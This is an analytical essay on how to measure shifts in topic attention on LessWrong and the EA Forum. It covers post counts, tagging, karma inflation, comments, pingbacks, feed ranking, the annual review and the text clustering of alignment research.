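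About eight months after the first estimate, Raemon said the team was seeing fewer stories about awakened chatbots and more reports of machine learning experiments that people without a background in the field had run with a model's help. These reports used interpretability vocabulary and sounded plausible at first glance, but often didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The team sometimes disagreed about whether one was legitimate. For anyone tracking interpretability, this is a more serious problem than the first wave, because moderators can no longer sort the submissions quickly and those that get through add to the count of interpretability posts.

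LessWrong's rules on AI-written text have also changed. By March 2025, its policy barred first-time writers from using any. Established users could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided typical chatbot style. A rough guideline was to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Text in a labelled, collapsible section was exempt as long as the post made sense without it.

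In 2026 LessWrong admitted that it had enforced this policy "very inconsistently on existing users" and replaced it. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised must now go in a block labelled with the model's name. Light editing, help with research, and code are exempt. Software automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. The new policy applies this check to established users as well as newcomers, and the team announced that it would lower the threshold.

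Some posts that would have appeared in 2025 will therefore be missing from 2026, and some topics may lose more than others. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, objected that several of his popular posts had relied heavily on a model to turn dictation into prose. Under a strict reading of the rule, he would have broken it or published on a personal blog instead. Moderators answered that the posts were fine and that none would have triggered the detector. The interpretability count therefore probably lost nothing in this case, but less prominent authors may publish elsewhere without asking.

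Rejected posts are public, so an analyst can sort a sample from each month by topic to see whether a topic's published count fell because people submitted fewer posts or because moderators rejected more.

### November 2025

The Inkhaven residency shows how far a single event can move the figures. Most of its 41 writers published their daily posts on their own blogs, but enough used LessWrong to transform its totals. Lightcone Infrastructure gives the numbers of posts, the average karma and the makeup of the month's top 20 (under November "2026", a misprint for 2025). The rest of the table follows by arithmetic:

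| | Posts | Share of posts | Average karma | Share of karma | Posts in top 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inkhaven authors | 212 | 28% | 50 | 42% | 11 |
| Everyone else | 536 | 72% | 27.8 | 58% | 9 |
| Whole site | 748 | 100% | 34.1 | 100% | 20 |

An Inkhaven post was about three times as likely as another post to reach the top 20. Eleven of the 212 Inkhaven posts did (5.2%), compared with nine of the 536 others (1.7%). Lightcone put the ratio at about two, which is the result of comparing Inkhaven posts with all posts, including those from Inkhaven.

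Higher karma is decent evidence that readers didn't regard the extra posts as filler, but not that daily writing produces better posts, because the participants weren't typical authors. *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* found that members of the LessWrong team wrote 21% of the Inkhaven words on the site, and well-known authors tend to get more votes whatever they write.

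A topic that no Inkhaven participant wrote about, with 40 posts in October and 40 in November, would fall from 8.4% of 477 posts to 5.3% of 748, a drop of more than a third. Without the Inkhaven posts, its November share would be 7.5%. That is still below 8.4% because the rest of the site also published more than the October total, partly due to Inkhaven's three imitators.

The same would happen to AI if participants wrote about it less than other people do. They probably did, since readers praised the range of topics that month, but neither of the two analyses gives a figure. If AI made up 60% of everyone else's posts and 30% of the participants', its share of the whole site would be just over 51%. A chart would then show a drop of nearly 9 percentage points, even though nobody had written less about AI.

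October is an imperfect baseline too. Some users were already taking part in Halfhaven, a similar but looser writing challenge, so the ordinary level of posting may have been below 477. An analyst comparing topics across these months could exclude the participants, but that would also remove posts they would have written anyway. Counting at most, say, four posts per author per month in any total is a gentler correction, and it also works for events the analyst doesn't know about.

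Counting words instead of posts barely helps, because the average post was only slightly shorter in November than in October, at about 1,950 words instead of 2,100. The number of words on the site rose by 45% in November, while the number of posts rose by 57%.

### How the grouping of tags changes the answer

Even with a reliable total, the result depends on which tags an analyst combines. The clearest examples come from the EA Forum, where users have tried to measure how the priorities of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, have shifted over time.

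One user downloaded every post and sorted the tags into categories, following the headings on the forum's tag page. AI, animal welfare, catastrophic risks and "other causes" each had roughly the same number of posts, and global development had about half as many. The shares had changed little over the years, apart from a gentle rise for AI and a peak for animal welfare in 2018–19. The user saw no clear recent trends.

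A commenter pointed out that the categories were partly arbitrary. Nuclear security, for instance, was listed under catastrophic risks but could equally have been listed under long-term risks. Merging the two categories would make work on existential risk look much bigger. The user agreed that splitting this work across several categories could make it look smaller, but noted that merging the two would require removing posts that appeared in both.

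If the study's results are rounded to simple proportions, four causes, including AI and catastrophic risks, have 100 posts each and global development has 50. AI then has 22% of the 450 posts. Combined with catastrophic risks, it has 44%, twice the share of any other category. If 25 posts belong to both, counting each once gives the combined category 175 of 425 posts, or 41%. An analyst could use the same data to report that the forum divides its interest evenly among causes or that one cause dominates. The commenter thought the trends might stay the same after regrouping even though the sizes changed, but that holds only if the merged parts grow at similar rates.

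Alignment topics have the same problem. On LessWrong, the tag for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, had only 59 posts in August 2026. But much of the research on that problem carries other tags: AI-Assisted Alignment (245 posts), Debate (150), Iterated Amplification (72), Factored Cognition (40) and Humans Consulting HCH (31). Together, the six tags cover between 245 and 597 posts, depending on how much they overlap. Scalable oversight has far fewer posts than corrigibility (216) if only its own tag is counted, but with all six tags it has more, and it may also have more than inner alignment (433).

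Sorting posts by hand doesn't avoid the difficulty. Two LessWrong users counted the policy posts in the same list of 33 AI posts. One judged by title and counted four or five. The other included anything relevant to policy and counted considerably more. Both definitions are reasonable, but a chart that switched from one to the other halfway through would show a trend that didn't exist.

A second EA Forum study, from July 2023, tested the popular claim that the movement's first wave, focused on global poverty, had given way to a second focused on the far future. It used monthly data from September 2014 to June 2023 for the 50 most common of about 950 tags. AI Safety began to climb only in late 2021, and the share of posts tagged Global Health & Development rose slowly. The study treated this as evidence against the claim, since the newer concerns seemed to have joined the old ones instead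 of replacing them.

Two features of the data complicate that conclusion. The first is that the tag "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022 and then declined as "AI Safety" rose, which puzzled the author. People had probably switched labels. A chart of "AI risk" alone would have suggested that interest was fading while the number of posts about AI was rising toward a record. The author suggested merging the two tags in future work.

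The average number of tags per post also rose over the period, from 1.6 to 3.9. When people attach more tags to each post, the share of posts with a typical tag rises even if people write about the same topics as before. This alone could have multiplied shares by 2.4 over the period. The slow rise in global health's share may therefore be partly or entirely due to the increase in tags per post, and if so, the topic might have lost ground.

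Another of the study's results is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares two topics subject to the same tagging habits. Posts tagged Longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future should be a priority) reached half their total number earlier than posts tagged Global Health & Development did. If longtermism had come later and displaced global health, the order should have been the opposite.

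Splitting each post equally among its tags also corrects for the extra tagging. The shares then always add up to 100%, and a general increase in tagging doesn't change them if the new tags are spread across topics in the same proportions as the old ones. Often, though, the new tags are spread differently. If authors start adding "AI Safety" and "AI Governance" to every post about AI but still give global health posts a single tag, it is better to merge the related tags before splitting the posts.

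## Karma, comments and links as measures of attention

A post count gives equal weight to a post that nobody finished and one that hundreds of people argued over. Karma, comments and pingbacks reflect how readers respond, but each also varies for reasons that have little to do with how much attention a topic gets.

### What goes into a karma score

A post's karma depends on how many members see it, how many of those vote, and how many points each vote is worth. Suppose 1,000 members see a post about the community's dating habits, 4% of them upvote it, and the average vote is worth 1.5 points, for a total of 60. A technical post that only 150 members see also gets 60 points if 20% of them upvote it and their votes are worth 2 points each. The posts have equal karma even though the dating post got more attention, because the technical post was better liked by the members who saw it.

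Posts with broad appeal are more likely to be among those with the most karma. The EA Forum's staff noticed that the ten posts from 2022 with the most karma were all about the effective altruism community itself, although community posts received less than a third of that year's karma. They thought this was because people interested in forecasting, animal welfare or global health often skip one another's posts, but all have opinions about the community. LessWrong's top three posts for 2024 had similarly broad appeal. Lightcone Infrastructure lists them as the site's own fundraiser (612 points), an album of songs released on April Fools' Day (590) and an archive of OpenAI emails (548). Judging alignment topics by how often they appear among the top posts will therefore underrate the technical ones. The median karma of all posts on a topic is a safer measure.

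Part of a post's score comes from its author's own vote. In July 2018 the LessWrong team changed the default so that new comments start with an ordinary upvote from their author, but posts still start with a strong one, according to *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018). On today's scale, a post by an author with 25,000 karma starts at 10 points, while a newcomer's starts at 1. This difference hardly matters for a post with 300 points, but it can matter for posts on small topics, many of which get only a handful of votes.

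Some readers also vote to move a score towards what they think it should be. In the discussion of that update, one user described strongly downvoting a comment with 18 points because it seemed to deserve only 10. Another participant defended the habit, arguing that if everyone simply voted for what they liked, a score would reflect quality multiplied by readership, whereas voting towards a target brings it closer to quality alone.

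Voting to bring a post to the score it seems to deserve may be good for the site, but it makes karma a worse measure of attention. If readers agree that a post is worth about 30 points and stop upvoting when it gets there, the score will be about 30 whether 100 people read it or 1,000. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

### Karma inflation

An EA Forum user tried to find out whether old posts had low scores because readers disliked them or because the forum had fewer readers at the time. The user downloaded the forum's posts from 2014 to March 2021 and calculated the average karma for each month. The query returned at most 5,000 posts, roughly the number on the forum, so it probably missed a few. The user assumed that the missing posts were random and that the overall trend was right, which seems reasonable if only a few were missing.

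Average karma rose over the period but levelled off in roughly the last two years. The user suggested that this might be partly because the number of posts was growing, with more than three times as many in 2020 as in 2018.

Commenters attributed a sharp rise in karma around December 2018 to new voting rules, so the increase doesn't show that posts got better. Until then, every vote had been worth 1 point. Under the system described in *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*, ordinary votes from users with at least 1,000 karma were worth 2 points, and everyone could cast strong votes.

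As far as the commenters knew, the forum never recalculated old votes, so an old post that still attracts readers has a mix of lower-weight and higher-weight votes. One post from 2014 had 70 points from 69 votes in 2019, and later had 179 points from 125 votes. The first 69 votes therefore averaged about 1 point each, and the next 56 averaged nearly 2.

LessWrong has changed its rules more often:

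- On the old site a vote was worth 1 point to the post's score, but authors earned ten times as much karma for a vote on a post as for one on a comment. Karma from those years still counts towards users' totals, so it makes some long-time users' votes heavier today.
- After the relaunch, every vote had the voter's full strength. Users could not choose between ordinary and strong votes until 1 June 2018, as a commenter on *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results* explained.
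- In February 2020 the team limited ordinary votes to 2 points. Users with the most karma had previously had 3.

Scores would have drifted upwards even if the rules had stayed the same. More people read the site than in 2017, and users who stay accumulate karma, which gives their votes more weight. When the LessWrong team shared its own charts in 2018, it dismissed the rise in karma as "mostly just inflation".

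### Correcting for the year

A simple correction is to divide each post's karma by the median for its year:

**adjusted karma = post's karma ÷ median karma of posts from the same year**

In this invented example, the older post has fewer points but did better by the standards of its time:

| | Post from 2013 | Post from 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Karma | 40 | 75 |
| Median karma that year | 10 | 25 |
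| Adjusted karma | 4 | 3 |

The median works better here than the mean because a few posts with several hundred points can raise the mean a lot. The EA Forum user divided karma by each month's mean. This ranked a 2014 post first and three 2015 posts 11th to 13th, but most of the top 15 were still from 2020 and 2021.

The EA Forum later added its own option to sort posts by karma divided by the average for roughly the month of publication. A reader soon complained that most of the top posts were no more than about a year old. That can happen if a growing forum gets more very popular posts, which reach higher scores, and also more unremarkable ones, which keep the average down.

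Dividing by the median has the same weakness, because it corrects for the typical score but not for the spread. Suppose the median is 20 in two years, but the top 5% starts at 60 points in the first year and 120 in the second. A post with 100 points has an adjusted score of 5 in both years, but is in the top 5% only in the first. Reporting each post's percentile within its year avoids this problem.

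Neither method deals with late votes. The formula uses the year a post was published, but the votes may have come at any time. One EA Forum post from 2015 had about 10 points for most of its existence, as its author remembered it, and drifted up to 59 after the rules changed. That made it the second-highest post from 2015 on the user's adjusted list. Its author didn't think it had been especially popular when it came out, and suspected that links from later posts had brought it new readers. Sorting by karma also became easier on the new site, which gave already popular posts another advantage. To correct for this, an analyst would need scores saved at, say, a month after each post appeared.

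The median also depends on which posts the site publishes. If moderators let in many weak posts, the median falls and every other post from that year gets a higher adjusted score without any change in its votes.

*Sort forum posts by* proposed weighting karma by how active the forum was in each month, as a rough proxy for the number of readers. This is closer to what an analyst wants to measure, but it ignores votes from later months. An analyst could also count votes instead of points, which removes the effect of vote strength but treats downvotes like upvotes.

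Dividing karma by the yearly median doesn't affect comparisons between topics in the same year, because the divisor is the same for every post. If interpretability posts had twice the median karma of governance posts in 2024, they still would after the correction. The correction also doesn't remove the difference in who reads and votes on the two topics.

### What comment counts respond to

People comment when they have something to add, which is much easier on some posts than on others. *Review Voting Thread*, which the LessWrong team posted in December 2020 to collect comments, had 35 points and 132 comments on LessWrong. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* had 98 points there but no comments.

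The two measures also disagree about ordinary posts. These six are from the top of the list for December 2025 on LessWrong (2025):

| Post | Karma | Comments | Karma per comment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity | 491 | 147 | 3.3 |
| Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse | 407 | 65 | 6.3 |
| 6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions | 357 | 89 | 4.0 |
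| Lightcone's 2026 fundraiser | 310 | 129 | 2.4 |
| Opinionated Takes on Meetups Organizing | 247 | 34 | 7.3 |
| AI in 2025: gestalt | 246 | 44 | 5.6 |

The fundraiser is fourth by karma but second by comments, while *Turning 20* is second by karma but fourth by comments. A fundraiser invites questions about money and plans, whereas readers can upvote a personal essay without having anything to say about it.

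The difficulty of a topic also affects how many comments a post gets. An EA Forum user who analysed that forum's data for 2023 pointed out that hardly anyone can give a considered opinion on the effect size in a nutrition trial, but almost anyone can produce a "scorching hot take about AI from first principles". I expect the same difference within alignment research, where a proof about logical uncertainty may get three comments because only a few dozen readers can check it.

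In 2018, a user published charts of LessWrong's posts and comments since the site began. One long-time member found it strange that AI alignment posts were getting so few comments compared with the decision theory posts of the early years, even though many more people must have been interested in alignment by then. If that impression was right, comments per post fell while interest in the subject grew. The old decision theory debates may have been easier to join, or the people who liked long arguments may have left.

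A second reader saw a slow decline in comments per post in the same charts. A member of the team replied that the median had risen slightly since the relaunch, while the average had probably stayed about the same. They thought this was mostly because Scott Alexander, whose posts attracted enormous numbers of comments, had moved to another blog. One author's departure can therefore keep the average flat even when typical posts get more comments, which is a good reason to report the median as well.

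Another user plotted the ratio of karma to comments over time and found an obvious break. The team member attributed it mostly to the changes in self-voting and the greater average weight of votes. Someone unaware of those changes could have concluded that readers had become more willing to upvote and less willing to comment. A ratio of votes to comments would at least exclude the change in vote weight.

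Many comments can come from a few people. Two users who exchange forty replies add as much to a topic's total as forty readers who leave one comment each. Counting distinct commenters on each post corrects for this, and the database includes their names.

Disagreement is harder to isolate. The EA Forum user who studied average karma also measured how divided voters were, using a formula from Reddit:

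**controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller of the two ÷ larger of the two)**

A post with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 60^0.2, or about 2.3. Many of the posts with the highest scores criticised organisations, norms or individuals. But a commenter noticed that the calculation apparently set the score to 0 for any post without downvotes. For a post with 50 upvotes, the first downvote raises the score from 0 to 1.08, and the second raises it only to 1.17. Changes in the monthly average could therefore mostly reflect how many posts got at least one downvote.

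### Links from later posts

A pingback takes more effort than a vote because someone has to write another post and link to the earlier one. Pingbacks can therefore show that people are still using an idea long after comments on the original post have stopped.

Critics and supporters both have to link to the post they are discussing, so a high pingback count indicates attention but not necessarily endorsement. The posts listed in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* include *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* and at least two whose titles indicate that they respond to it, *On A List of Lethalities* and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The list includes both *The shard theory of human values* and a post whose title begins *Contra shard theory*. Authors also link to their own work, especially within a series, so it helps to count links from other people separately.

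In December 2023 Raemon published a table of LessWrong posts from 2022 ranked by pingback count. Ranking them by karma gives a different order, as one would expect if many readers like some posts but don't return to them, while later authors keep using a term or argument from others. The pingback comparison somewhat favors posts from early in the year, because when the table appeared, a post from January 2022 had had 23 months to collect links and one from December about 12.

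Over longer periods the advantage of older posts is much larger, because a link can only come from a post written afterwards. Counting only the links from a post's first twelve months gives every post the same amount of time, but it favours posts from years when the site was busy. LessWrong published 1,703 posts in 2018 and 5,330 in 2022, so a post from the end of 2021 had about three times as many chances of a link in its first year as one from the end of 2017. Dividing the link count by the number of posts published in those twelve months removes most of that difference.

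The same method works for topics. Counting how many of this year's posts link to any earlier post on a topic would show whether people still build on it, even if nobody writes posts mainly about it any more.

### How the front page directs readers

Readers can only vote on posts they come across, and LessWrong's front page has a large influence on which ones those are. For years the site ranked recent posts with a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a technology news site. *Take the wheel, Shoggoth* gives it as:

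**score = karma ÷ (age + b)^a**

Here *a* and *b* are constants, and a larger *a* makes posts sink faster. A post that gets a few early votes stays visible longer, which brings it more votes. Two equally good posts can therefore end up with very different karma because one was posted on a quiet morning.

The team also adjusts the formula by topic, and since January 2023 it has added 10 karma to posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling when ranking them. According to *LW Filter Tags*, the aim was to remind people that the site was not defined by its interest in AI. The boost doesn't change a post's displayed score, but it matters a good deal for new posts. It doubles the ranking score of a post with 10 karma and adds only a tenth to that of a post with 100. If *a* were 1 and *b* negligible, doubling the score would let a post keep its place until it was twice as old.

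An AI post without a Rationality or World Modeling tag doesn't get this boost, so it will probably collect somewhat fewer votes than an equally appealing post on rationality. This will affect a comparison of AI and rationality karma before and after January 2023. It mostly won't affect a comparison between two AI topics, unless posts on one of them often carry one of those tags too.

The boost applies only to readers who haven't set their own preferences. Readers can hide any tag's posts or adjust the karma used to rank them, for example by halving it or adding 25 points. Changes in these settings could therefore change a post's karma. If many people who are tired of AI hide the tag, the remaining voters on AI posts will be those who like the subject, and average karma could go up or down. The EA Forum has similar settings, but *Follow and filter topics and an update to the community* mentions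 that anyone can see the unpersonalised front page by logging out.

Recommendations make it harder to reconstruct how the site affected the attention posts received. The experiment in *Take the wheel, Shoggoth* fed users' viewing and voting histories to a commercial service, which suggested posts from the whole archive in a separate tab. The team expected this to weaken a benefit of the common front page, which let people assume that others had seen the same posts and focused discussion on a few of them. Personal recommendations spread readers over more posts, including old ones, so comments per post could fall with no loss of interest, and posts from 2015 could start getting votes again.

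On 28 May 2025 the team went further with a personalised feed, announced in Ruby's *LessWrong Feed* (2025). It mixes posts, comment threads and short notes, and gives more weight to authors the reader follows. Ruby promised to explain how the feed chose items and to let readers adjust it, except for the suggested posts, which came from the more opaque recommendation engine. Ruby admitted that very few users change their settings, so the team's defaults matter most.

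The feed was first tested on some readers and later replaced the front-page section that listed new comments from across the site. One user who liked the old section said that they had been more likely to get an answer when they replied to fresh comments, and that the feed made it harder to tell which discussions were worth joining. If others felt the same, comment counts from before and after mid-2025 aren't strictly comparable.

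The public data don't record which posts the site showed to whom, so an analyst can't tell whether a topic lost karma because readers rejected it or because fewer of them saw it. The best available precaution is to compare topics whose visibility should have changed equally.

### Three rankings of the same year

The user who analysed the EA Forum's data for 2023 ranked that year's topics by the number of posts, the number of comments and the total karma of the posts. Each measure put a different topic first:

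| Topic | Rank by posts | Rank by comments | Rank by karma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI safety | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Building effective altruism | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Community | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Existential risk | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Cause prioritization | 5 | 4 | 4 |

People wrote most about AI safety, but they commented most on posts about the community, which had just been through the collapse of FTX and several other controversies. Three tags for criticism of effective altruism were in the top ten by comments, but none were by posts or karma. Animal welfare was tenth by posts and eighth by karma but was not in the top ten by comments.

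The rankings by total karma favour topics with many posts. The same user also calculated average karma for topics with at least 20 posts. Criticism of organisations and of the movement's culture ranked near the top, while Large Language Models had the fourth-lowest average and Decision Theory the seventh-lowest. Depending on the measure, AI safety was the forum's leading topic in 2023 or came third, and posts about language models were among the least popular.

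A change during the year also affects those comparisons. The forum's staff had moved community posts off the main front page because they were crowding out everything else. Comments dropped quickly in the first months of 2023, and the end of the controversies and the new front page may have caused much of this drop. AI safety was the most frequent topic from March, which the user thought was probably due to the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

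### The annual review

LessWrong has one measure designed to exclude the excitement of a post's first week. Each winter, users judge the posts of the previous calendar year, so every post is between one and two years old when the results come out. Users nominate posts for about two weeks, write reviews for about a month, and then vote for another two weeks. Each voter has a limited budget, and each extra point of support for the same post uses more of it than the one before.

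Few posts reach the final round of LessWrong's annual review. For 2022, users nominated 579 of 5,330 posts and voted on 168 in the final round. For 2024, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users nominated 671 of 4,826 posts, and 196 had at least one review and a positive vote total. Those 196 were about 4% of the year's posts, so a topic with 50 posts a year would have two among them on average. The review can help identify a topic's lasting contributions, but it covers too few posts to track small topics from year to year.

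Karma only weakly predicts review votes. Among posts in the final vote of the first review, which covered 2018, the correlation between the two was 0.355, so differences in karma accounted for about an eighth of the variation in votes. Without one post that voters had apparently marked down because of who wrote it, the correlation was 0.425. Both figures probably understate the relationship for the site as a whole, because they cover only nominated posts and leave out hundreds that almost nobody liked.

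The relationship was fairly clear up to about 150 karma and much looser above that. One user saw this as weak evidence that very popular posts attract votes because they are already popular. Another possible explanation is that the old rule, under which every vote had full strength, applied to posts from the first five months of 2018.

*Karma Police* found a similar result on the EA Forum. It compared the top 150 posts in a vote on the forum's first decade with the top 371 by inflation-adjusted karma, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. More than half of the 150 were missing from the karma list, and the analysis gave each of those an arbitrary rank of 1,000. The exact correlation depends on that choice, so the number of missing posts is more informative.

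The review isn't independent of karma, because people are more likely to vote on posts they have read, and high-karma posts have more readers. For 2023 and 2024 the team also multiplied each review vote by the voter's strong vote power, so long-standing users' votes counted for much more. Of the 363 people who voted on the 2024 posts, only 135 cast six or more votes.

Rankings can depend heavily on whose votes are counted. In the review of posts from 2020, voters as a whole ranked a tool for estimating Covid risk far ahead of everything else. Users with at least 1,000 karma ranked a draft report on AI timelines first, and it also won easily among Alignment Forum members. Reputation also plays a part, and one participant in the first review worried that people had been ranking posts by prestige instead of by truth or usefulness.

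Even so, the review's results sometimes match the first reaction. Eight of the top ten posts from 2022 were about AI, and the top two, *AGI Ruin* and the "Death With Dignity" essay, had both drawn strong reactions at the time. A post by Joe Carlsmith won the review for 2024. He wrote none of that year's four highest-karma posts but had six in the review's top 50. The 2024 results appeared on 7 February 2026. On the same timetable, users won't finish judging the posts of 2025 until early 2027, so anyone who wants to know what alignment researchers are paying attention to now has to rely on the faster measures.

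## Sorting posts by their text instead of their tags

Tags, votes and links all depend on what people chose to do with a post. An analyst can instead use software to group posts by their wording, which applies the same rule to a post from 2012 and one from 2022. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) did this for the alignment literature in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They extracted the forum posts on 21 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so their findings are dated. The study is still relevant because analysts use similar methods and because the team caught an error in its own data that had made a growing literature look like a shrinking one.

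### From a post to a cluster

Kirchner and colleagues collected about 54 million words from forums, blogs, books, newsletters and interviews. For the main analysis they kept the two largest sources that didn't duplicate each other. These were 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has reviewed them. The team sorted these 2,845 articles in four steps:

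1. They took each article's title and abstract. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.
2. SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers, converted each text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. No single number means anything to a reader, but articles on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. A method called k-means divided the vectors into five clusters. It places five centre points, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
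4. The team looked up who had written the most articles in each cluster, gave the cluster a name, and compared the name with the most common words in its articles.

They also used a technique called UMAP to reduce the 768 numbers to two, so that they could draw each article as a dot on a flat map. K-means grouped the articles by their full vectors, not by their positions on the map, although the paper presents the map before the clusters. Clustering the full vectors is safer because going from 768 dimensions to two discards a lot of information, and two articles can end up side by side on the map without being much alike.

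The table gives the size of each cluster and the number of its articles credited to its five most prolific authors:

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | By top five authors (at most) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 444 (45%) |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and respecting it | 670 | 165 (25%) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 75 (13%) |
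| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 163 (29%) |
| AI governance | How humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI | 383 | 70 (18%) |

The sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of articles in the analysis. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and overlap between clusters can't be the cause because k-means puts each article in exactly one. The sizes may come from a different version of the dataset, since the team extracted the forum again in June 2022, but at about two posts a day the forum would have gained only about 150 by then. The alignment foundations cluster's true share of the 2,845 articles is between 22%, if all the extra articles are in it, and 35%, if none are.

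### What the clusters showed

The number of articles published each year rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of that growth came from the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 and gave people somewhere to publish ideas they might otherwise have shared only by email.

The field began with alignment foundations, and the other clusters later grew relative to it. The paper shows each cluster's share over time only in a chart, without numbers, and the chart may understate the change. A companion chart, supposedly of articles per year, has a vertical axis that runs to 2,500. That is several times what the field published in any year, so the chart probably shows running totals. If the chart of shares also uses running totals, new trends show up in it slowly. Suppose foundations made up 60% of the first 500 articles and 20% of the next 500. Its share of the running total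 would then be 40%, twice its share of the newer articles.

The three more theoretical clusters (foundations, value alignment and governance) appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, partly because the forum suits quick, informal writing. Agent and tool alignment appeared mostly on arXiv. Counting topics on the forum alone in 2022 would therefore have made the field look much more theoretical than counting papers would have.

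Some of this division could come from style rather than subject. A paper's abstract and the opening paragraphs of a blog post read differently even when they describe the same experiment, and SPECTER was built for papers. On the team's map, posts and papers tended to occupy different regions, though the regions blended into each other. Researchers often publish a paper on arXiv and a summary on the forum, so an analyst could test for an effect of style by checking whether both versions fall in the same cluster.

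### Five authors and nearly half a topic

Most researchers in the data had written fewer than five articles, but six had written more than 60. This concentration was greatest in alignment foundations. Stuart Armstrong had 154 articles there, Scott Garrabrant 95, Abram Demski 94, John Wentworth 57 and a pseudonymous author called Diffractor 44. Together they accounted for 444 of the 988 articles in that category, or 45%.

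The true figure is a little lower, because an article by two of the five counts once for each of them. Garrabrant and Demski wrote the *Embedded Agency* series together, for example. But the overlap is probably small, because the forum didn't let all users list co-authors until 2019 and most of its posts have a single author. It is probably larger in agent alignment, where Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, the two most prolific authors, have often published together.

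If the five leading authors in alignment foundations had all halved their output, the cluster would have lost up to 22% of its articles, and the topic would have appeared to decline. The same change in tool alignment would have removed only 6%. When a few authors write much of the work on a topic, a drop of a fifth could come from five people changing jobs, but in tool alignment it would require a change among many more authors.

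One author can also shift the post counts for several topics at once. Armstrong was among the top five authors in four of the five clusters, with 239 articles across those four. An analyst can check for this by recalculating each trend without its most prolific authors. If a decline disappears, the next step is to find out what those authors are doing now.

### The decline on arXiv that didn't happen

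In the team's first plot of articles by year, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. This made it look as if alignment researchers were abandoning papers for blog posts.

Kirchner and colleagues instead suspected that their own collection of papers was incomplete. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand from other reading lists, a newsletter and their own knowledge, but these additions didn't fully cover the papers published since. The contrast with the forum's posts, which the team had downloaded automatically and in full, was a useful warning.

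To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier to score how likely a paper is to be about alignment. The positive examples were the alignment papers they already had, and the negative examples were 1,679 papers that those papers cited but that weren't about alignment. They trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the remaining 20%.

The classifier achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen alignment paper a higher score than a randomly chosen paper of the other kind. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1. This classifier ranked the wrong paper higher in a quarter of such pairs. The test was hard because papers that alignment researchers cite tend to resemble alignment papers. The classifier reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics and accepted posts from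 the Alignment Forum.

The team then scored every paper in arXiv's main AI section and kept those that scored above 75%, a cut-off they chose after looking at the scores of forum posts and reading some of the papers. The dataset lists 4,621 papers from this search, more than six times the original 707. With these included, the decline disappeared, and the number of arXiv papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

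The case that the decline was false is strong, and it would be strong without the classifier, because the age of the bibliography explains it. The case for the new, steep rise is weaker. The paper doesn't report how many of the 4,621 papers were really about alignment, and a classifier can produce a rise by itself when the pool it searches is growing. In this invented example, it detects 60% of alignment papers and wrongly accepts 5% of the others:

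| | First year | Later year |
|---|---:|---:|
| All AI papers | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Alignment papers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alignment papers accepted | 600 | 600 |
| Other papers accepted | 1,950 | 3,950 |
| Total accepted | 2,550 | 4,550 |

The count grows by 78% although the amount of writing about alignment has not increased. Reading a random sample of the accepted papers from each year would reveal the problem, because the on-topic share would fall from 24% to 13%.

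The missing papers also affect the chart of cluster shares, which the team made from the original 707 papers. Most of the missing papers were from 2020 onwards, and agent alignment and tool alignment appeared on arXiv, so those two topics must have had a larger share of recent work than the chart shows. When the team redrew the map with the new papers, the clusters were still in distinct regions. This supports the boundaries between topics but doesn't correct the shares.

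LessWrong's tagging drive of 2020 could have produced a false decline in the same way.

### What text sorting gains and loses

Sorting posts by their text removes the largest weakness of tags, their uneven coverage from year to year. It also gives every post exactly one topic, so the shares add up to 100%. But a post that uses interpretability to look for deception can be counted under only one of those topics, and a post that fits no topic is still assigned to the cluster with the nearest centre.

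The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. Kirchner and colleagues plotted how far articles were from their cluster's centre for different numbers of clusters and chose five, roughly the point beyond which adding more reduced the distance only slightly. They acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. It mattered a lot, because none of the five clusters is interpretability. Interpretability was one of the biggest tags on LessWrong by August 2026, and an analyst still using the five clusters from 2022 couldn't have followed its rise.

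Naming the clusters also takes judgement. The third cluster is called "tool alignment" in the main text, but the word cloud for the same articles is headed "language modeling" in the appendix. Similarly, "agent alignment" becomes "reinforcement learning". A reader who wanted to know whether interest in language models was growing would find a chart under only one of the two names. The clusters are only groups of similar texts, and the paper warns that articles in the same cluster may not share a method or a research agenda.

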